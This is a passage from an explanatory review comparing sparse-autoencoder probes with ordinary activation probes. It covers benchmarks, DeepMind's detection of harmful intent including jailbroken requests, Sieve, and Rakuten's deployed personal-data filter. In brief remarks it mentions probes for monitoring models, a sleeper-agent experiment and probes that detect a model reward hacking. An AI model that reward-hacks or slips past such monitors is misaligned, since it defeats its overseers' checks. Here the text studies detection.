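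For each dataset, the researchers picked the method with the highest AUROC on validation examples kept out of training, then scored it on separate test examples. They did this once with only the five ordinary methods and once with SAE probes added. The difference between the two test scores is what someone would gain from having SAE probes available. The researchers call this the "quiver of arrows" approach.

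Running every method and reporting the best test score would exaggerate the benefit of any method added. Suppose two methods are equally good, and luck moves each one's test score by a standard deviation of one point. The higher of the two scores is then 0.56 points above the true level on average, even though adding the second method brings no real improvement. A practitioner can't get this gain, because they have to choose a method before seeing the test results. Kantamneni and Engels write in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that they made this mistake. SAE probes seemed to be better on some very noisy datasets until they chose the method by its validation score.

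With ample, balanced data, the validation scores favoured an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. That was expected. The four harder conditions were the real test:

| Condition | What the researchers varied | Comparison | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Pool with and without SAE probes | No meaningful gain |
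| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | Pool with and without SAE probes | No meaningful gain |
| Label noise | Up to half of the labels flipped | One SAE probe against logistic regression | No meaningful gain |
| Distribution shift | Altered test texts for 8 datasets | One SAE probe against logistic regression | Often worse |

The last two conditions needed a direct comparison because their validation examples are misleading. In one condition some are mislabeled, and in the other they come from the wrong distribution.

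The pool puts SAEs at a disadvantage, because every extra candidate is another chance to choose a probe that did well on the validation examples by luck. With very few examples, many methods got perfect validation scores, and Kantamneni and colleagues broke these ties in favour of the SAE probe. But SAE probes also had lower average scores than ordinary probes in direct comparisons, so the pool isn't the reason for the negative result. The researchers had also given SAEs a small advantage by using test results to decide which SAEs, and how many features, to use throughout.

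They repeated the experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, except those on distribution shift, and again found that SAE probes had no advantage on average, though they did noticeably better on a few datasets. They also compared eight SAE designs from 2023 and 2024 on a smaller Gemma model. Newer designs were slightly better for probing, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

Interpretable features should have helped most under distribution shift. One of the failures there was on a task to detect the phrase "living room", where the altered test texts were in French. An SAE feature with a label about living rooms and parlours had an almost perfect AUROC in English but only 0.64 in French. It was more active on the English phrase than on any of its translations into 15 languages, and it did not respond to the French one at all. The label was right about the English texts, but the feature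 seems to have represented an English expression rather than the idea of a living room.

Goodfire's results at Rakuten, which also involve training on one kind of text and testing on another, favor SAE probes. Results on eight datasets can't show how probes perform under every shift, but they do rule out a general rule that SAE probes are more robust.

### When the evidence is spread over many tokens

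In an earlier result from 2024, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic reported that SAE probes were slightly better than ordinary probes at detecting text about biological weapons. Their SAE probes used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt, so they could detect a telling word in the middle of it. The ordinary probe used the highest value of each entry in the activation vector across the prompt. This is a poor way to combine tokens, because single entries usually don't represent anything in particular.

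Kantamneni and colleagues tried the same approach on 60 of their datasets. SAE probes that read only the last token had beaten ordinary probes on 2.2% of datasets. The share rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes could use the whole text and the ordinary probes still couldn't.

They then gave the ordinary side a probe that can also read the whole text. An attention probe learns two directions, q and v. The first decides how much each token counts, and the second decides what it counts for:

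weight of token t = exp(q · xₜ) ÷ (sum of exp(q · xₛ) over all tokens s)

score = sum over all tokens of (weight of token t) × (v · xₜ)

Suppose a text has three tokens, with q · x equal to 0, 0 and 3. The weights are then about 0.05, 0.05 and 0.91. If v · x is 1, −1 and 4, the score is about 3.6, almost all of it from the third token. When this probe was added to the pool, and SAE and ordinary probes could each use either the last token or the whole text, the SAE probes' win rate fell to 8.7%.

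So more than half of the apparent improvement came from reading more of the text, which doesn't require an SAE. The remaining wins are few, and the exact rates aren't very informative. The three percentages would fit one, nine and four wins out of 46 datasets, but the paper describes a sample of 60.

Gallifant and colleagues (2025) had reported that SAE probes beat ordinary ones on safety-related datasets. They too gave the SAE probes many tokens and the baselines only one. They also reduced each feature to "on" or "off", which made the probes worse when Kantamneni and colleagues tried it.

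*AxBench*, which also tests steering, gives similar results for detection. On two Gemma models, simple methods such as subtracting average activations detected concepts best, and SAEs were not competitive. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that the benchmark was not entirely fair to SAEs, but their partial rebuttal is about steering and does not change the detection result.

### Detecting harmful intent at Google DeepMind

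In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar comparison of probes on one practical task, detecting whether a user was asking for something harmful. A request still counted as harmful if a jailbreak had caused the model to comply.

For training, the researchers used harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark, some of them placed inside jailbreaks, and ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. They also made harmless prompts out of harmful text, for instance by asking how many words it contained, so that a probe couldn't succeed just by detecting alarming words. The out-of-distribution test used other datasets, two jailbreaks absent from the training data, and new harmless tasks such as repeating the text in capitals. There were 4,046 training examples and 3,850 out-of-distribution test examples.

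An ordinary linear probe on Gemma 2 9B had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training data, 1.0 on new examples of the same kind and 0.999 on the out-of-distribution test. No single SAE feature fit even the training data well. A probe on about 20 features did fit it, and was nearly as good as the linear probe on new examples of the same kind, but it was distinctly worse out of distribution, where the researchers had expected it to do better.

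They suspected that their SAEs, which they had trained on general text, had missed concepts that matter mainly in conversations. Further training on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

The researchers also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation, with no limit on the number of features. Their AUROC was about 0.002 lower than that of a probe on the original activations for similar examples, and 0.048 lower out of distribution. With the further-trained SAEs, the out-of-distribution gap was 0.039. Some of the information that made the ordinary probe robust was therefore in the SAE's error term, so no choice of features could recover it.

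The task was not ideal for finding an advantage, because the linear probe was almost perfect and SAE probes could at best have tied with it. The researchers had also used SAEs to find flaws in the training data, and fixing these before the comparison probably helped the linear probe. But they would have been encouraged if the SAE probes had come a close second while working in a noticeably different way.

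After this, the team gave SAE research a lower priority. Smith and colleagues describe their probing results as "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own". They also cite the study of 113 datasets, other groups' failures at steering and at making models forget dangerous knowledge, and known faults in SAEs. The two probing studies aren't fully independent, since Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both. The team was most worried that so much work had produced so few clear successes. It planned to look at model diffing, deceptive model organisms and models that reason in writing. It kept SAEs as a tool, particularly for exploring puzzling behaviour, and did not tell others to stop working on them.

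Ordinary probes did very well in the same experiment. Smith and colleagues were surprised that a method needing so little compute handled a complicated concept so well, and they expect linear probes to be useful for monitoring frontier models.

### What a loss says about the SAE

In a public exchange with Nanda, Samuel Marks disputed that these results can be used to judge the quality of SAEs. He argued that even if an SAE split activations perfectly into concepts that people understand, with nothing missing, a probe on a few of its features might still generalise no better than an ordinary probe. In his view, the experiments test whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a small number of sensible concepts, and that could be false however good the SAE is.

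A commenter on *Takeaways* suggested why even a perfect SAE might lose to an ordinary probe. A task such as judging whether one sentence follows from another may depend on more concepts than the SAE probe can use. Or the model may not represent the relevant concept in the layer the researchers chose. An ordinary probe can make up for this by combining many weakly related signals. Kantamneni and colleagues had used layer 20 for every task because it was best on average for the ordinary methods. Another commenter accepted that the choice favours those methods somewhat, but doubted that it made a big difference.

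Nanda answered that his change of mind did not rest on the probing experiment alone, and that his team disagreed about how much weight it deserved. But he argued that if SAEs are justified by their usefulness, they should help with tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. He would have been content with SAE probes that were slightly worse than ordinary probes. A large gap suggested to him that the SAEs had not found the right concepts, either because the SAEs were poor or because harmful intent isn't a single concept inside the model.

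Marks's objection doesn't matter to anyone who just needs a detector, because the ordinary probe was better whatever the reason. But the objection is sound as an argument about evidence, because nobody has shown that good SAEs would have beaten the ordinary probe. Kantamneni and colleagues accept that even the model's "true" features might offer only a mild advantage. They suggest testing this on models trained to play board games, where researchers know what the features should be.

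But the objection doesn't apply to DeepMind's experiment with reconstructions. Those probes could use everything in the reconstruction, so a limit on the number of concepts can't explain their lower scores. The lower scores are direct evidence that the SAEs left out something relevant. Marks already accepts that poor reconstruction is a fault of SAEs in particular.

He counts a probe as a method from outside interpretability if it serves only as a classifier and nobody uses its direction to understand the model. He therefore takes the wins for ordinary probes in the other results as evidence that interpretability in general is less necessary than people thought.

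Marks proposes a fairer test, in which people decide which features a probe may use based on their understanding of them, as in SHIFT. Kantamneni and colleagues ran a small version with OpenAI's o1 as the judge. For three tasks with altered test texts, they took the eight features that differed most between the classes, and o1 used the features' labels to rank them by relevance. Using only the most relevant feature raised the AUROC by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, but the third task needed all eight features. Both gains were much smaller than the losses caused by altering the texts.

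o1 also made at least one odd mistake in its ranking. For "living room", it ranked a feature about laboratory equipment last, but that feature had the highest AUROC of the eight on the French texts. The feature's label may have been wrong, or the feature may have detected some quirk of the French texts. A careful person reading the labels would presumably have removed it too.

### SAEs with random parts

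If good SAEs don't reliably make good probes, a bad SAE may also score well as a probe. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* by training SAEs with some parts fixed at random values.

An SAE has an encoder, which computes how active each feature is, and a decoder, which holds the features' directions. In one version, the decoder's directions were random and fixed. In another, they could move during training but had to stay fairly close to their random starting points. In the third, the encoder's directions were random and fixed, so training could adjust only the decoder and the thresholds at which features became active.

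The main results come from the second version of the partly random SAE, tested on Gemma 2 2B. It scored 0.69 on probing with a single feature, against 0.72 for a normal SAE. On how well labels predicted a feature's activity, it scored 0.87 and the normal SAE 0.90. On editing one fact about a subject without disturbing others, it scored 0.73 and the normal SAE 0.72.

These results are less damaging than they look, because "fairly close" still allowed a lot of learning. The directions had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting points (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle). A direction could therefore turn by up to 37 degrees, which is enough to raise its cosine with another, fixed direction from 0 to 0.6. By comparison, two random directions in this model typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The encoder was also free to learn, and a probe uses only the encoder's output.

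The stricter versions fell further behind on most measures. With fixed random decoder directions, the editing score was between 0.57 and 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for a normal SAE. With a random encoder, only about 30% of features had labels that scored above 0.7.

The version with a random encoder is the relevant one for probing, and it still scores worryingly high. In one setting its accuracy was 0.65, compared with 0.70 for a normal SAE and 0.50 for guessing, so random directions gave three-quarters of the normal SAE's improvement over guessing. Korznikov and colleagues point out that with tens of thousands of features, almost any concept will match some of them by chance, and the test uses labels to pick the best one. The random directions in the sleeper-agent experiment did well for the same reason.

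This supports Marks's view that probing scores are a poor measure of how well an SAE has decomposed the activations. But it doesn't strengthen the case for SAEs, because it means the respectable probing scores that researchers have often cited in favour of SAEs are weak evidence too.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested four SAE designs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions. When some directions were much more common than others, as concepts are in real text, every design explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, nearly all of them common. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. If real SAEs also miss rare concepts, that could explain why DeepMind's SAEs improved after training on chat data.

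Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They propose that new designs should clearly outperform the partly random versions. That is a sensible minimum, though a design could meet this standard and still produce worse probes than raw activations.

### Sieve

The best-known case in which SAEs were reported to outperform other methods is Sieve, which Karvonen, Pai and colleagues at Tilde Research published in December 2024. The task came from Benchify, a company that used a language model to write software tests. Benchify wanted tests without regular expressions (compact patterns for matching text, also called regexes) because tests that used them raised more false alarms. The model kept writing regexes anyway. Changing the prompt tended to make it break other instructions, and having a second model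 rewrite the answers hadn't solved the problem either.

The Sieve team found SAE features that were active when the model was about to write a regex, and steered the model away from regexes only when those features were active, whereas an instruction in the prompt affects everything the model writes. The SAE features worked better than detecting and steering along directions from ordinary probes, which the team had trained on examples they put together themselves. Training the SAEs on a billion tokens of Python code and related instructions took only about nine hours on an A100, a common data-centre chip, according to their download page, Tilde Research's *sieve coding*.

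This is consistent with the probing studies, because the task was different. The Sieve team wanted to change what the model wrote, and a good classifier was only part of that. Regexes are also simple and distinctive, so an SAE trained on code is likely to represent them with their own feature, whereas harmful intent may be a mixture of many concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues gave both kinds of probe the same labelled examples, while the Sieve team had trouble making a dataset that isolated the use of regexes.

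Marks thinks that most of interpretability's value lies in cases of this last kind, where people can't get data that separates what they want from what they don't. When he argued this in the discussion of DeepMind's results, a commenter doubted that such cases would be common if people put as much effort into making data as into interpretability. Sieve doesn't resolve the disagreement, because examples of code with and without regexes are awkward but possible to produce, and ordinary probes might have won with a better dataset.

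The comparison also left out a method that needs neither a probe nor an SAE, in which a short program checks the finished code for a regex and makes the model try again if it finds one. If a tenth of the outputs contained a regex, the model would need 1.1 attempts on average. When readers suggested this, Karvonen agreed that it was a strong baseline the team hadn't considered. He thought the model would have to rewrite whole blocks rather than single lines, because it has often written the surrounding code to fit a regex before it writes the regex itself. Benchify had not put Sieve into production.

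## Detecting personal data at Rakuten

Unlike Benchify, Rakuten deployed a system that reads SAE features. Goodfire built it with Rakuten, and they published a joint report in October 2025.

People who write to Rakuten's AI agents sometimes include names, addresses, phone numbers or email addresses. Rakuten wanted to remove these before anything else processed the message. Goodfire's *How Rakuten secures reliable AI experiences for 44M+ monthly users*, a marketing case study, says the aim was to keep customers' data from reaching the companies that supply the models.

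The filter would run on every message, so it had to use little compute. It also had to miss as little personal data as possible in both English and Japanese, and to label individual tokens, because a label for the whole message wouldn't show which parts to remove. Each token gets one of five labels: name, address, phone, email or none. Given "Send it to Aiko Mori at aiko@example.com", the software could then pass on everything except the name and the email address.

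The hardest constraint was the training data. Rakuten didn't want anyone to train on its customers' personal data, so Goodfire used synthetic messages that a language model had written. Real messages were more varied in format and length, and contained a different mix of personal data. The final test did use real messages, so somebody had labelled the personal data in them. The privacy rule, more than a complete lack of labels, therefore prevented Goodfire from training on real messages.

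### From message to label

The filter reads the activations of a smaller "sidecar" model, Llama 3.1 8B, rather than those of the model that answers the user. It runs the sidecar next to the main model and ignores whatever the sidecar would have written. This works even if the main model belongs to another company that doesn't give customers access to its activations.

The software first splits a message into chunks of up to 128 tokens, with an overlap of 32. A message of 320 tokens makes three chunks: tokens 1–128, 97–224 and 193–320. Goodfire explains that activations grow as the context gets longer, which can confuse a probe unless something controls the length. For each token, the software takes the residual stream vector h at the end of layer 12 and computes

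z = BatchTopK(W h)

label = classifier(z)

The vector h has 4,096 entries and z has 32,768, one for each SAE feature. The matrix W turns activations into feature activations, and BatchTopK keeps the largest of these and sets the rest to zero. Goodfire's version picks the largest across a whole sequence, so some tokens can keep more features than others. The SAE had already learned its features from English and Japanese web text. Multiplying by W takes about 134 million multiplications per token, less than 2% of the number in a full pass through an eight-billion-parameter model.

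The classifier is a random forest, which trains many decision trees on random parts of the data and combines their predictions. Each tree assigns a label by applying a series of tests, such as whether feature 812 is above 0.4.

### Exact and partial matches

Goodfire scored whole items of personal data, such as a full address, instead of single tokens. An exact match requires the predicted item to begin and end at the right tokens. A partial match requires only that at least half of the item's tokens get some personal-data label, even the wrong one. An invented address of six tokens shows the difference:

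| Prediction | Exact match | Partial match |
|---|---|---|
| All six tokens labelled "address" | Yes | Yes |
| All six, and also the next word | No | Yes |
| Only the first three | No | Yes |
| Four of them labelled "name" | No | Yes |
| Only the first two | No | No |

The share of personal-data tokens left visible would measure leakage more directly than either the exact match or the partial match. Masking an extra word fails the exact match even though it leaks nothing, and masking only three of an address's six tokens passes the partial match even though half the address stays visible.

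### SAE probes against the other probes

There were three test sets. The first contained synthetic messages like those in training, the second mixed in synthetic messages made to look more like real ones, and the third contained real messages from Rakuten. Recall was the main measure.

Goodfire reports that the SAE probe had higher recall than every other probe and was "considerably more robust" to the shift from synthetic to real data. This surprised the researchers because Smith and colleagues had found that SAE probes did worse than linear probes when the test data differed from the training data.

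The probes differed in more than their inputs, however:

| Probe | Input | Classifier | Class weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE probe | SAE features | Random forest | No |
| Activation probe | Raw activations | XGBoost | No |
| Activation probe, for comparison | Raw activations | Random forest | No |
| Attention probe | Raw activations | Attention | Yes |
| Attention probe on features | SAE features | Attention | Yes |

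XGBoost also uses decision trees, but builds them one after another so that each corrects the errors of those before it. Goodfire also tried logistic regression, and kept the best-performing classifier for each kind of input.

Class weights make errors on rare labels count for more. Goodfire weighted each label by the square root of one over its frequency, so if 95% of tokens were "none" and 1% were "email", an error on an email token would count almost ten times as much. This usually raises recall on rare labels, which should have helped the attention probes on Goodfire's main measure, but they still lost. The weights also can't explain why the SAE probe beat the activation probes, because none of those probes used class weights.

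The choice of trees is more of a problem. Each split in a tree of this kind tests one number, which suits SAE features because a single feature often corresponds to a concept, while a single entry of a raw activation vector usually doesn't. Suppose a token belongs to a name whenever h₁ + h₂ is greater than 4. A linear probe can represent that rule exactly, but a tree trained on the raw activations has to approximate the diagonal boundary with many small steps, whose positions depend on the training examples. If an SAE feature happens to track h₁ + h₂, the tree needs only one split.

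Logistic regression on raw activations, the usual baseline, lost to XGBoost in Goodfire's trials. But Goodfire doesn't specify whether it compared the classifiers on synthetic or real messages. If it used synthetic ones, logistic regression may have done slightly worse on them but transferred better to real ones. The attention probes, which learn directions as a linear probe does, held up better on real data than the tree-based activation probes. They still did worse than the SAE probe, even after an extensive search over settings and designs, so the use of trees probably explains only part of the gap between the activation probes and the SAE probe.

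The attention probe on SAE features also performed worse. Any advantage from the features appeared only with a random forest, so the result is best credited to the combination of the features and the random forest.

SAE probes have had positive results outside Rakuten too. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) agrees with Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic that SAE probes outperform raw-activation probes if they use each feature's highest activation in the text. But the study also found that simply giving the model a prompt about the task along with the text, then reading its activations, improves ordinary probes. This helped most when there were few training examples or the test data differed from the training data. Rakuten's problem clearly fits the second condition, but Goodfire's report doesn't include a probe of this kind.

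### The smaller model that did at least as well

The SAE probe's strongest competitor was DeBERTa, a much smaller language model from Microsoft that people use to classify text rather than write it. Goodfire fine-tuned it on the same task. The SAE probe did as well as DeBERTa on exact matches and worse on partial matches.

Every exact match is also a partial match. So if two methods have the same number of exact matches, the one with more partial matches found at least half of some items that the other mostly or entirely missed. The filter's main purpose is to avoid missing personal data, so DeBERTa arguably did better.

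DeBERTa may have benefited from using the text on both sides of each word. If a message begins with "Rose Tanaka", its vector for "Rose" can reflect the surname. Llama's vector for "Rose" depends only on that word and the text before it, so it can't use the surname to tell whether "Rose" is a name or a flower.

Goodfire acknowledges the result and says that people shouldn't use probes in some contexts. It argues in their favor that one sidecar can serve many probes. Adding a new kind of check to a fine-tuned model means either training it further, which risks harming what it already does, or running another model. Once the sidecar is running, adding a probe takes almost no extra compute and leaves the existing probes unchanged.

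That is a sensible argument, but it depends on how many checks a company needs. If the sidecar costs as much to run as ten copies of DeBERTa, sharing it saves money only from the eleventh check onward. Two Rakuten managers, Saito and Hirate (2025), list three types of guardrail in *楽天グループにおけるAI Safety対策について*, slides about AI safety that they presented to Japan's communications ministry. These look for personal data, toxic or malicious content, and prompt injection, meaning input written to override a model's instructions. Three small fine-tuned models would probably still be cheaper to run than one Llama 8B, although they would take more work to train and maintain.

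Sharing a sidecar is an advantage of probes in general, including probes on raw activations. Apart from the better transfer in this case, an SAE adds features that people may be able to read. A developer could check whether the classifier relies on a feature for surnames or on some quirk of the synthetic messages. Goodfire says its initial investigations found the features very interpretable, but it doesn't include those results in its report.

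Regular expressions are an even simpler baseline for two of the four categories, since they can match email addresses and most phone numbers. They need no training data, so they avoid the problem of transfer from synthetic to real data. Names and addresses are much harder to match this way. Goodfire doesn't compare the probes with regular expressions or a ready-made detector of personal data, so it's unclear how much of the task needed a language model.

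### What the cost comparison covers

Many companies would do this job by prompting a large model to find the personal data. Goodfire compared its probe with several such models and found two with similar accuracy. GPT-5 Mini cost about 10 times as much as the probe, and Claude Opus 4.1 about 500 times as much. On a volume of messages for which the probe cost $1,000, that would be $10,000 or $500,000. (The customer story puts the lower end at 15 times instead of 10.)

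The savings come from using a small sidecar and, as Goodfire points out, apply to ordinary activation probes as well, so they aren't a reason to prefer SAE features. The comparison doesn't include DeBERTa, which is smaller and would presumably have been cheaper still.

Besides its cost, a prompted model can also raise a privacy problem. If the purpose is to keep personal data away from outside providers, sending every message to one of them to be checked defeats that purpose. Rakuten would have needed a contract that allowed this, or a model running on its own machines.

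Llama 3.1 8B was the natural candidate for Rakuten's own machines because the company would be running it anyway. In Goodfire's most striking comparison, prompting Llama to find personal data gave an F1 of 51%, while using the SAE probe on the same model gave 96%.

Goodfire takes this as a sign that a model's internals can hold information that prompting doesn't easily bring out. That's true, but the comparison was between a method trained on labelled examples of the task and a model that had only a prompt. The prompted model also had to write out its findings, and a small model can easily copy a passage wrongly or start it one word too late. The 45-point gap therefore combines the effects of training, output format and access to activations.

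Fine-tuning Llama itself on the same synthetic messages would separate these better. Goodfire concedes that fine-tuning can succeed at this task, as it did with DeBERTa, a much smaller model that did about as well as the SAE probe or better. Most of the 45 points may well come from training. Attributing any of them to the SAE in particular would require the same figure for a probe on raw activations.

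An F1 of 96% is also consistent with recall anywhere from 92.3% to 100%, so up to 77 of every 1,000 items of personal data could be missed. The lower limit assumes perfect precision, which gives a recall of 0.96 ÷ (2 − 0.96). In discussing the 96%, Goodfire doesn't say whether it was measured on synthetic or real messages, so it shouldn't be taken as the accuracy of the system in use.

### Why the result differs from earlier ones

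On synthetic test messages, SAE probes beat activation probes in Japanese and in English and Japanese combined, but not in English alone. Goodfire cautions that the Japanese results aren't directly comparable with the others, because they came from the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B and a slightly different kind of SAE.

Goodfire offers four reasons why its results might differ from those of Kantamneni and colleagues, who found no advantage for SAE probes across 113 datasets, and from those of Smith and colleagues:

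- The difference between synthetic and real messages may be larger than the shifts in those studies.
- Goodfire's SAE had only eight times as many features as the activation vector has entries, while most earlier ones had 32 times as many. A larger SAE splits concepts into narrower features, which may transfer less well when there is little data for the probe.
- The task was to label tokens, while the earlier studies gave one label to a whole text.
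- Much of the data was in Japanese, which Llama 3.1 8B doesn't officially support.

A large shift can't be the whole reason, since SAE probes also did better on Japanese and mixed messages that resembled the training data. The size of the SAE is also a doubtful explanation, because the Japanese SAE had 32 times as many features as entries and its probes still did better. That test involved no shift, though, and Goodfire's suggestion is about transfer. Labelling tokens seems a more promising explanation. A name or an email address is concrete and appears at a particular place in the text, so an SAE is more likely to have a feature for it than for something like harmful intent.

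The Japanese data fits the English exception best, but Goodfire doesn't explain why an SAE should help with a language the model handles less well. The random forest also belongs on the list, because Kantamneni and colleagues used logistic regression on their SAE features.

Goodfire also tested wrong labels by changing the labels of random personal-data tokens, corrupting between 1% and 50% of the training data. SAE probes generally did better than activation probes at every level of corruption, in English too. Kantamneni and colleagues had found no meaningful gain from SAE probes with wrong labels, but they tested a different kind of error. Goodfire's errors turned one kind of personal data into another, such as a name into an address. This does little harm to a filter that masks both, and it doesn't count as an error under the partial match. Labelling a name as ordinary text would be dangerous,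 because it teaches the classifier to let names through.

### What Goodfire's staff said in 2026

Two Goodfire employees discussed SAE probes in February 2026 on the Latent Space podcast episode *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*. The show notes list hallucination, harmful intent and personal data as tasks on which classifiers trained on raw activations sometimes beat SAE features. Someone who read only the notes might wrongly conclude that Goodfire had withdrawn its claim about Rakuten.

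In the recording, Myra Deng, Goodfire's head of product, does include personal data in that list. She says the company tried SAE probes first on many such tasks, and raw activations seemed to work better "in many cases". This surprised her because SAEs are supposed to isolate the concepts a classifier would need. Her colleague Mark Bissell then says an SAE-based approach had been the most generalisable for personal data. Deng agrees that it worked well in the published Rakuten case, and thinks this was largely because the data was noisy. She says SAE probes haven't had the same advantage with good datasets.

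So the Rakuten result stands, but it is an exception in the experience of the company that reported it. Later in the conversation, Bissell says that when people know which behaviour they want to target, training a probe for it is often better than hoping an unsupervised method finds the right direction. These remarks deserve some weight because both speakers work for a company with a commercial interest in interpretability, yet they were describing the limits of one of its best-known tools.

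Deng's explanation is plausible but imprecise. The training messages came from a language model, so "noisy" could mean that the labels were wrong, that the messages poorly matched real ones, or both. The wrong-label experiment partly supports her explanation.

Bissell adds that much of the difficulty was unrelated to the choice of probe. The way the tokeniser splits Japanese text caused many bugs, and the need to label tokens ruled out the simpler version of the task that a researcher might have chosen.

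### Confirmation from Rakuten

Twelve employees of Goodfire, the seller, and Rakuten, the customer, wrote the October 2025 report, and both companies had reasons to want a success. Rakuten was already an early partner of Goodfire when Balsam, Deng and colleagues (2024) thanked it in *Goodfire Ember*, which launched Goodfire's interpretability platform.

The report nevertheless discloses the DeBERTa baseline, the English exception and the conflict with earlier studies. The customer story, however, credits the system with "best-in-class recall" and doesn't mention DeBERTa, which had better recall on partial matches.

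Nobody outside the two companies appears to have repeated the experiment. Repeating it exactly would require Rakuten's private messages, but researchers could check the main claim without them by training the same probes on synthetic text and testing them on any legally obtained collection of real messages with labelled personal data.

Rakuten employees co-wrote the paper, so the company has in a sense confirmed the deployment. Its other public statements confirm only that it filters personal data. Rakuten's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (April 2025) said that the company develops and applies guardrails that remove personal data from the inputs and outputs of generative models. Rakuten answered "N/A" to a question about its research and investment in several areas, including interpretability.

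In the slides from October 2025, Saito and Hirate show a guardrail that detects names, email addresses and phone numbers, and a customer-service assistant for Rakuten's mobile network that masks personal data in what users type. Rakuten's Japanese patent on the masking method has an application number from 2023, the year before its partnership with Goodfire began. The slides mention neither Goodfire nor SAEs.

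According to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' meeting minutes, *AI セキュリティ分科会（第 3 回）議事要旨* (2025), a committee member asked whether Rakuten's guardrails were open-source tools or its own work. Saito answered that Rakuten had itself developed the ones it was presenting. He added that products from well-known cloud companies were also available, and that each service could choose and combine several tools.

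This is consistent with Goodfire's account, since the mobile assistant and the agent platform may use different filters, or Rakuten may be describing a jointly developed system as its own. But the SAE probe may be one of several ways Rakuten detects personal data, and there is no public information about how much traffic goes through it.

The best evidence that the system was still running in 2026 comes from Deng, who said on Latent Space in February that it goes through all of Rakuten's user queries every day. This is again the seller's account. That same month, Goodfire announced in a notice on an older post, *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, that it had retired its SAE demo interface and API. A filter on Rakuten's own servers wouldn't need either of them, so the notice isn't evidence that the filter has stopped. Goodfire still builds probes for other purposes.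 Its *Models know when they're reward hacking* (September 2026) describes probes that detect when a model is cheating to get a better score. Whether Rakuten still uses the SAE probe is not publicly known.

No other company seems to have documented an SAE classifier for sensitive data in commercial use, so Rakuten's may still be the only one.

### How much the deployment proves

A slow filter would slow down Rakuten's agents, and one that masked too much would make them misunderstand customers. At the ministry's meeting, Saito said that excessive protection makes a service less convenient, and gave the example of a travel booking in which a place name contains a forbidden word. Rakuten's decision to use the SAE probe on customers' messages is therefore good evidence that it was accurate, fast and cheap enough for the job. Very few interpretability methods have met that standard, and benchmark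 scores can't show that a method meets it.

Rakuten's decision is much weaker evidence that the probe was the best choice. Goodfire describes the partnership as an evaluation of interpretability-based methods, and the plan was to test probes and deploy the ones that performed best. DeBERTa served as a baseline. Rakuten hasn't published its reasons for choosing the probe. It may have wanted to add more checks later, valued readable features, or preferred the probe because it had already spent a year working with an interpretability company.

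The deployment also doesn't show how much personal data the filter stops, because neither company has released figures from live use, such as the share of personal data that gets through or how often the filter masks something harmless. A simple way to get comparative figures would be to run DeBERTa silently on the same messages for a few weeks and have authorised staff check the cases where the two methods disagree.

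Using the filter also doesn't require understanding the sidecar any better. The forest takes feature activations as numbers and would work the same way if nobody had labelled the features. Under the definitions that require a causal test, an SAE probe is no more mechanistic than a linear probe, and Goodfire reports no experiment in which it changed the features to see what Llama would do.

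## Finding causes nobody had specified in advance

Rakuten knew beforehand what its filter had to find. The target was also known in advance in most of the comparisons that SAEs have lost to simpler methods, and some researchers think this explains the losses. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position* (2025; ICML 2026 proceedings) that SAEs may be poor tools for acting on known concepts but still good ones for discovering unknown concepts. An unknown concept can be a familiar one, as long as the researcher couldn't have named it in advance as the answer. For example, an editor knows what surprise is but may not know that it predicts which headlines people click on.

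The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. In the tests that SAEs lost, somebody chose a concept first, and the method then had to detect it, steer towards it or make the model forget it.
2. Those jobs have good alternatives. A probe on raw activations has more information than one on SAE features, and prompting steers a model well because developers train models to follow instructions.
3. Finding a concept that nobody has named takes a list of candidates, short enough to search and precise enough to be informative. An SAE supplies such a list.
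4. Once a candidate has a name, people can check it without the SAE, by labelling the data for that concept directly.
5. So an SAE can be useful for discovery even if its features are unreliable detectors.

A feature that misses half of all surprising headlines would make a bad detector of surprise, but it can still suggest a hypothesis to test. If a researcher then labels the headlines for surprise and finds that surprising ones get more clicks, the result is sound despite the feature's misses. The test has to use fresh data, because even if none of a sparse autoencoder's 10,000 features has anything to do with clicks, about 500 will pass a 5% significance test by chance.

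Checking the concepts on the list can expose false discoveries, but it can't reveal concepts that are missing because the SAE has no feature for them. In the experiment with artificial activations described earlier, most SAE designs recovered common directions but missed nearly all the rare ones, which may be the most valuable to discover.

The first step has exceptions too, since Rakuten's categories were known and the SAE probe still beat the other probes. Peng and colleagues allow for this. They say only that SAEs' losses on known concepts shouldn't put people off using them for discovery, and don't claim that SAEs are useless for known concepts.

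The best evidence for the third step comes from a method for generating hypotheses about text. Movva and colleagues trained an SAE on vectors that represent whole texts, picked the features that best predicted some outcome, such as a headline's popularity, and had a language model describe what the texts with each feature had in common. Each description became a hypothesis. This produced more hypotheses that were statistically significant than the same method without the SAE, prompting a language model, or using topic models or short phrases. Raters also found its hypotheses more helpful. Movva is also the second author of the position paper, so independent replication would be welcome. Still, the method was tested against serious alternatives, and few claims about SAEs have been.

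However, the method analyses headlines, not a model. Its success is evidence that SAEs are good at sorting text into themes, but it is little evidence about whether they reveal how a network works. The position paper's other main example does concern a network. When an Anthropic model wrote a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", a feature for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line, which ended in that word. Interventions supported the idea that the model had planned the rhyme, which hardly anybody would have known to train a probe for.

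### Known concepts without labels

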